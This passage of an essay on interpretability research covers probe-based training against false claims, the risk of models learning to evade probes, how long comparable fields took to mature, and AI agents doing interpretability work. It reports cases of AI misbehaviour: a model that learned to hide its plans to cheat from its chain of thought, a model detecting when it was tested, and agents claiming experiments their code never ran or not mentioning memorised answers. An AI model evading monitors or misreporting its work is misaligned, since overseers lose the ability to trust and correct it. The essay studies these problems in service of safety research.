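The researchers first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, to check claims in Gemma's answers by searching the web. They used the results to train probes on Gemma's activations. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score its retractions and corrections, and training rewards responses that score well. These scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the model in training.

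The trained system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of this reduction came from corrections made while it was writing.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections fixed or withdrew false claims | 13 |

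The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 possible corrections each time and using the probes to choose among them. Without inserted corrections, the trained model's reduction was 31%. The original model did about as well when the researchers inserted corrections wherever the probes flagged a claim. So the probes were very useful, but more for correcting the model's answers as it wrote them than for changing its weights.

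Prasad and colleagues found only small side effects on the measures they tried. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't just become more cautious. Its scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas paying Gemini to check the responses would have cost about $344,000.

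However, the probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and Gemma mishandled 42% of those they caught. Gemini judged the final results with much the same procedure that produced the probes' training labels, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked many of the judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

### Would a model learn to fool the probe?

Many safety researchers object to any training that rewards a model for what an interpretability tool reports. A probe is useful as a check because training hasn't rewarded the model for evading it. If training rewards a model when the probe finds no deception, the model could become honest, or it could keep deceiving people in a way the probe doesn't detect. Developers would see the same probe result in both cases.

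Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, described an OpenAI experiment to McGrath and Balsam as a warning. Researchers penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat. The model cheated less at first, but with more training it began cheating again without writing about its plans. Labenz said the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training a model this way "the most forbidden technique". Other researchers have shown that models can learn to evade detectors that read their activations.

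McGrath agreed that some versions of the idea are hopeless. If training sends gradients back through the probe, it can directly adjust the model's activations to evade the probe without changing the model's behaviour. Goodfire prevents this by attaching the probe to a frozen copy of the model and giving the model being trained only a score for the text it writes. To fool the probe, the model would have to find text that is wrongly scored as a good correction. McGrath thinks learning to make better corrections was easier.

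The limited results support this. The probes ranked responses about equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, so training hadn't made them useless. When Goodfire trained for longer, the model became incoherent before it learned to evade the probes. McGrath also cited experiments by FAR AI, a safety research group, which suggested that the method needs an accurate probe and fails immediately if gradients pass through the probe.

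False claims are an unusually favourable case, though, because researchers can check them independently. A frozen copy can recognise only the errors that the original model could have recognised, so a model might still earn rewards for plausible mistakes. Prasad and colleagues could look for these mistakes by searching the web, but a web search can't reveal whether a model is secretly planning something. Without an independent check, developers might not notice that a probe had stopped working.

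This would matter even more if developers relied on interpretability for their final safety check, as Dario Amodei has proposed. McGrath suggests using different tools for training and testing. During training, developers need tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, because they have to run them on every example. To test a network before release, they could use slower tools, such as models that answer questions about activations, or AI agents that investigate a network at length.

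This precaution is sensible, but McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical. A model that learns to hide something from one tool may hide it from others too, especially if they share assumptions about how networks represent information. McGrath is more hopeful about testing with tools that make fewer of these assumptions. But AI auditors with natural language autoencoders usually failed to find a planted aim, even in a model that nobody had trained to evade them.

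An auditing game could test the proposal. Researchers would plant the same flaw in two copies of a model, train one against a set of interpretability tools, and give both to auditors who use different tools. If the flaw was still in the trained copy but the auditors found it less often there, the separation would have failed. McGrath said researchers should run serious auditing games of this sort before anyone uses the technique on a leading model. Balsam said he wouldn't currently recommend using it to make a model less deceptive, and that there may be some purposes nobody should ever use it for.

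### How much reading has writing needed?

Editing a network has required less understanding of it than the phrase "read first, then edit" implies. Yang, Tang and colleagues found good places to edit by trial and error. ROME uses gradient descent to find the value it inserts, and Goodfire trained its probes on claims that another model had checked. Each project needed some access to the network's internals, but none needed an explanation of how the network worked, or even an agreed list of its parts.

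Reading more of a network could reveal an edit's side effects in advance, as reading more of the genome does in gene editing. With ROME's formula, anyone can calculate exactly how much an edit will change the edited layer's output for another subject. Nobody can yet follow that change through the remaining layers to the model's answers, so researchers make the edit and then test for damage. To provide edits with known side effects, interpretability researchers will have to predict which unrelated answers an edit will change before making it, and do so better than someone who knows only which fact it replaces.

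## How long other fields took to mature, and whether interpretability has that long

Any field learns to predict the side effects of a change only late in its development. Genomics and software both took decades to get from their first practical tools to methods people could rely on without knowing the inventors.

| Field | First practical tools | Shared standards | Routine dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|
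| Genomics | 1977: practical DNA sequencing | 1996–1997: agreed rules for releasing sequences and for their accuracy | 2013: US regulator authorises the first modern sequencer for clinics |
| Software | 1957: the Fortran compiler | 1966: first official standard for a programming language | 1992: revised rules for software in aircraft |
| Interpretability | 2013: pictures of what image networks respond to | None yet | A few narrow uses, such as detecting personal information |

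By these dates, genomics took 19 years to reach shared standards and 36 to reach dependable use, and software took 9 and 35. Every date is open to argument. Genomics had a public database with a common format by 1982, which would cut the 19 years to five. The 2013 date is when regulators trusted a machine to read DNA, but doctors still can't say what many variants do. The weakest date is probably 1966, because that standard covered only one language. Programmers still had no agreed way of building programs, which is why they met at Garmisch two years later. The 1992 date applies only to aircraft software, and Shaw would not have accepted it for software in general.

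The starting date for interpretability matters even more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the field back to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986 on how networks spread a concept over several neurons. Others would start with Zeiler and Fergus in 2013, or with the circuits programme in 2020. Adding the intervals from the other two fields gives very different results:

| Start | Standards, at the pace of genomics | Dependable use, at the pace of genomics | Standards, at the pace of software | Dependable use, at the pace of software |
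|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2005 | 2022 | 1995 | 2021 |
| 2013 | 2032 | 2049 | 2022 | 2048 |
| 2020 | 2039 | 2056 | 2029 | 2055 |

Changing the starting point shifts the estimated date for dependable use by 34 years, while changing the comparison field shifts it by one year. Two examples are too few to support a forecast, but they suggest it would be unusual for a field to mature within ten years of its first tools.

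### What sped genomics up

GenBank, a public American database of DNA sequences, opened in 1982 with about 600 entries. Journals later made authors deposit their sequences there. In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that their laboratories would put any assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters online, preferably within 24 hours. These Bermuda Principles let other laboratories use a sequence and find mistakes in it long before anyone published a paper about it.

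Interpretability researchers also share a good deal. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, an improved way to read the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. They released the code, the lenses and a public demonstration on an open Qwen model. But outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude, because its weights are private, and Goodfire has withheld some details of how it selects what a model learns. A more basic difference from genomics is that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn mostly different features. GenBank worked because two laboratories that sequence the same DNA should get the same letters, but a public database of features would be a collection of separate results that nobody could merge.

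Genomics benefited greatly from the falling cost of sequencing DNA, which had been its main expense. In interpretability, recording a network's activations has always been easy. Most of the effort goes into working out what they mean, which until recently researchers had to do themselves.

Protein research shows how a good common test can make results credible. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did far better than its rivals in 2020, other biologists had good reason to believe the result.

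Researchers have quickly built benchmarks for interpretability. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including MIB (2025), which scores methods for finding circuits, and InterpBench (2025), a set of networks whose circuits are known. None has become a test that everyone has to pass. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* was still proposing a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

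Outside inspection is the weakest of the four. A 1988 law requires American clinical laboratories to pass regular inspections, and since 2015 they have been able to test their machines with reference DNA whose sequence has been carefully established. AI has had some outside investigations. In one, three people from two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together when they hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Patel interviews one of the three in *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). But no inspector certifies that probes meant to detect deception actually do so.

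Eric Ho told Sequoia Capital that the field needs a "unique third-party perspective", which he hoped Goodfire could provide. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* has since reported talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Goodfire's researchers might do better work with access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI bought the company, but they could no longer examine those models as outsiders.

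### Did thermodynamics make steam engines safe?

Roelof Botha told Ho that people have often used medicines and engines without understanding the science behind them. Ho answered with the example of the steam engine, whose builders made boilers bigger and raised the pressure. This worked well until the boilers exploded. Once scientists had developed thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, "things started becoming a lot safer". Ho concludes that AI can advance a long way as a black box, but that people need a science of it before they can design it deliberately.

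Engineers began making steam engines safer before thermodynamics existed. Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used steam engine in 1712, and its low pressure made violent explosions uncommon. Explosions became a serious problem after about 1800, when engineers such as Richard Trevithick turned to high-pressure steam. After one of Trevithick's boilers exploded in 1803 and killed several men, he added a second safety valve that the operator couldn't adjust. Sadi Carnot published his founding work on thermodynamics in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson formulated its laws around 1850.

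Experiments had already cleared up some mistakes by then. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied boiler explosions with money from the US government. Its tests ruled out a popular theory that overheated boilers split water into explosive hydrogen. In 1852 Congress required pressure tests, licensed engineers and government inspectors for steamboats. Deaths from explosions fell, though inspection was far from perfect. In 1865 the boilers of the overcrowded steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,100 people died.

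Thermodynamics alone did not make boilers on land safe. In the early 1900s, decades after the theory was developed, American boilers were still exploding hundreds of times a year. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. The state then wrote detailed rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers turned rules of this kind into a national code, completed in 1914–1915. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though boiler pressures rose.

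The code's central formula shows how theory and rules combined:

allowed pressure = (strength of the plate × thickness × strength of the seam compared with the plate) ÷ (radius × 5)

The formula limits a boiler to 110 pounds per square inch if its radius is 30 inches, its steel plates are three eighths of an inch thick and can bear 55,000 pounds per square inch, and its seams are 80% as strong as the plate. Doubling the radius halves the limit. The formula answers Ho's question about how big a boiler can safely be, but the theory behind it is the strength of materials, which engineers had before thermodynamics. Laboratory tests supplied the strength of the steel. The formula divides by 5 as a safety margin for everything it leaves out. Inspectors had to make sure that rust hadn't thinned the plates.

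Nobody can divide the credit exactly, but the timing suggests that inspection, testing and rules contributed most, along with a modest theory of what to measure, which is encouraging for pragmatists. Thermodynamics did more for efficiency.

But boilers are much easier to test than language models. Stress rises in proportion to pressure, so a boiler that survives one and a half times its working pressure will probably survive ordinary use. A language model's inputs have no similar scale, so passing a difficult test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in an easier but unfamiliar situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also detect when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may not match its behaviour in ordinary use. AI testing may therefore need more theory than boiler testing did, and Ho's conclusion could be right even though his example doesn't support it very well.

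### The field's own deadlines

In 2025 Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. Ho was bolder, telling Sequoia Capital the same year that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out".

AI companies and forecasters have set dates for the AI progress that interpretability has to keep up with. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now think that AI that can replace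 the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

| Forecast or goal | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems (Anthropic) | 2027 | Not reached |
| "MRI for AI" (Amodei) | 2030–2035 | Open |
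| Researchers fully understand neural networks (Ho) | 2028 | Far off |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Reached |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | OpenAI reports strong progress |
| AI that can replace the best AI researchers (AI Futures Project) | 2027 | Forecast recently moved earlier |

Anthropic has a few weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and about a year if it means by the end of 2027. Its AI auditors still missed a planted aim most of the time, and Lindsey doesn't yet trust its newest tools as a main safeguard. Anthropic seems unlikely to get from there to detecting most problems within a year. Its change of priorities does put more effort into detection, which may help with this goal but make Ho's harder to reach.

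Ho's prediction has two years left. He said fulfilling it might require rethinking the basic units of a network, and Goodfire's return to neurons is an attempt to do that. The gap is still very large, because nobody has shown that a language model still works when all of its neurons are replaced with their descriptions.

Even if interpretability matures as the MRI forecast predicts, it could be too late. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will be able to replace the best researchers at least three years before Amodei's earliest date. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could use part of it for interpretability, but even two years would not cover that gap. Forecasts of AI progress can change, though. Before the November update, even the group member with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI would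 replace the best researchers before 2029, and an estimate that moved so far in one update could move back.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

The time other fields took to mature reflects how fast people worked, but AI agents may soon do most of the work in interpretability. Genomics also sped up when, after years of preparation, the Human Genome Project's laboratories used automated machines to produce most of their draft sequence in about fifteen months from 1999. Goodfire was already using agents for interpretability research in 2025. Ho argues that such methods improve along with the models that run them, but Botha suggested that the task might be Sisyphean because the models to be explained keep growing too.

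tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. That would be very useful, since developers could trust a small, well-tested model to examine a new one. The direct evidence for such similarity is mixed, since few neurons recurred even across the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared.

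Khan and colleagues tested agents on circuits with known answers. Their benchmark has 84 small transformers built from readable programs and then retrained to look more like ordinary networks. One of the programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The agent is told which components make up the circuit. For each component, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and tries again if the test refutes it.

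| Model running the agent | Right type of role | Description score (0 to 1) | Right account of the whole task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There are only five types of role, and 72 of the 163 components have the same one, so an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. Even the best agents' descriptions averaged only slightly above 0.5, the score for a partly correct description. The circuits also have only about two components each. The agent running on Claude correctly explained eight of the ten components in a harder case, a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model.

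Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are probably out of date, but the pattern of failures may last longer. The better agents usually started from sensible hypotheses but then planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or reached no conclusion.

Checking is harder when nobody built the network to have a known answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that human researchers had already explained in published papers. It ran 6,382 experiments and other tool calls, and its explanations matched the published ones fairly well. The researchers then found several reasons to distrust the match:

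- Claude could recite one of the circuits from memory, down to the position of each attention head. It never mentioned this while working. GPT-5, which graded the answers, showed signs of knowing the circuit too.
- A single request to Claude, with a fixed set of results and no chance to experiment, did about as well as the agent.
- Some of the human answers were doubtful. One paper had labelled an attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new examples that token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

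The agent was using the experimental results to some extent, not just its memory of the circuit. When the researchers scrambled those results, its accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 70% of the signal was noise.

They also tried a check that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change gives a distance between any two heads, and each head then gets a score:

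score = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

Here a is a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. A good grouping scores close to 1. Random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' between 0.02 and 0.21. The experts did better than the agent on every circuit, but their top score of 0.21 suggests that their groups were not very distinct either, so an agent that matched them might still produce weak explanations.

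Language models did most of the grading in both studies. Khan and colleagues used two models and kept the lower score, after confirming on ten tasks that the models' grades largely agreed with human judges' grades. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR AI, describes a system that evaluates research done by AI agents. The system checks whether the agents followed their plans, reruns their experiments and extends their findings. Agents sometimes claimed to have tested the effect of removing a component when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker concludes that automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is at least partly automated too, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the automated evaluators.

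People could still check an explanation by using it. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a good criterion, using the example of a family doctor who gets a prediction from an AI system. The explanation should help the doctor notice when the prediction is wrong. Trials with real experts would take far longer than the agents' own work.

AI agents do best at research when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The study tested training methods rather than interpretability, and public benchmarks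 already measured the faults. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts automated progress in interpretability too, but only if computers can verify it.

A standard formula from computing shows how much depends on verification. If agents take over a share p of the work and do it s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If agents do half the work a hundred times as fast as people, the whole field moves only about twice as fast. If they do 90% of it at that speed, the field moves about nine times as fast. Counting from 2020, interpretability would reach shared standards in 2039, 13 years from now, if it matured at the pace of genomics. To reach them by the end of 2028, it would have to move six and a half times as fast, so agents working at a hundred times human speed would need to take over about 85% of the work, including the checking. Agents can already check whether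 a description predicts a neuron's activations, or whether an auditor has found a planted flaw, but there is no automatic score for whether an auditor has missed a flaw that wasn't planted.
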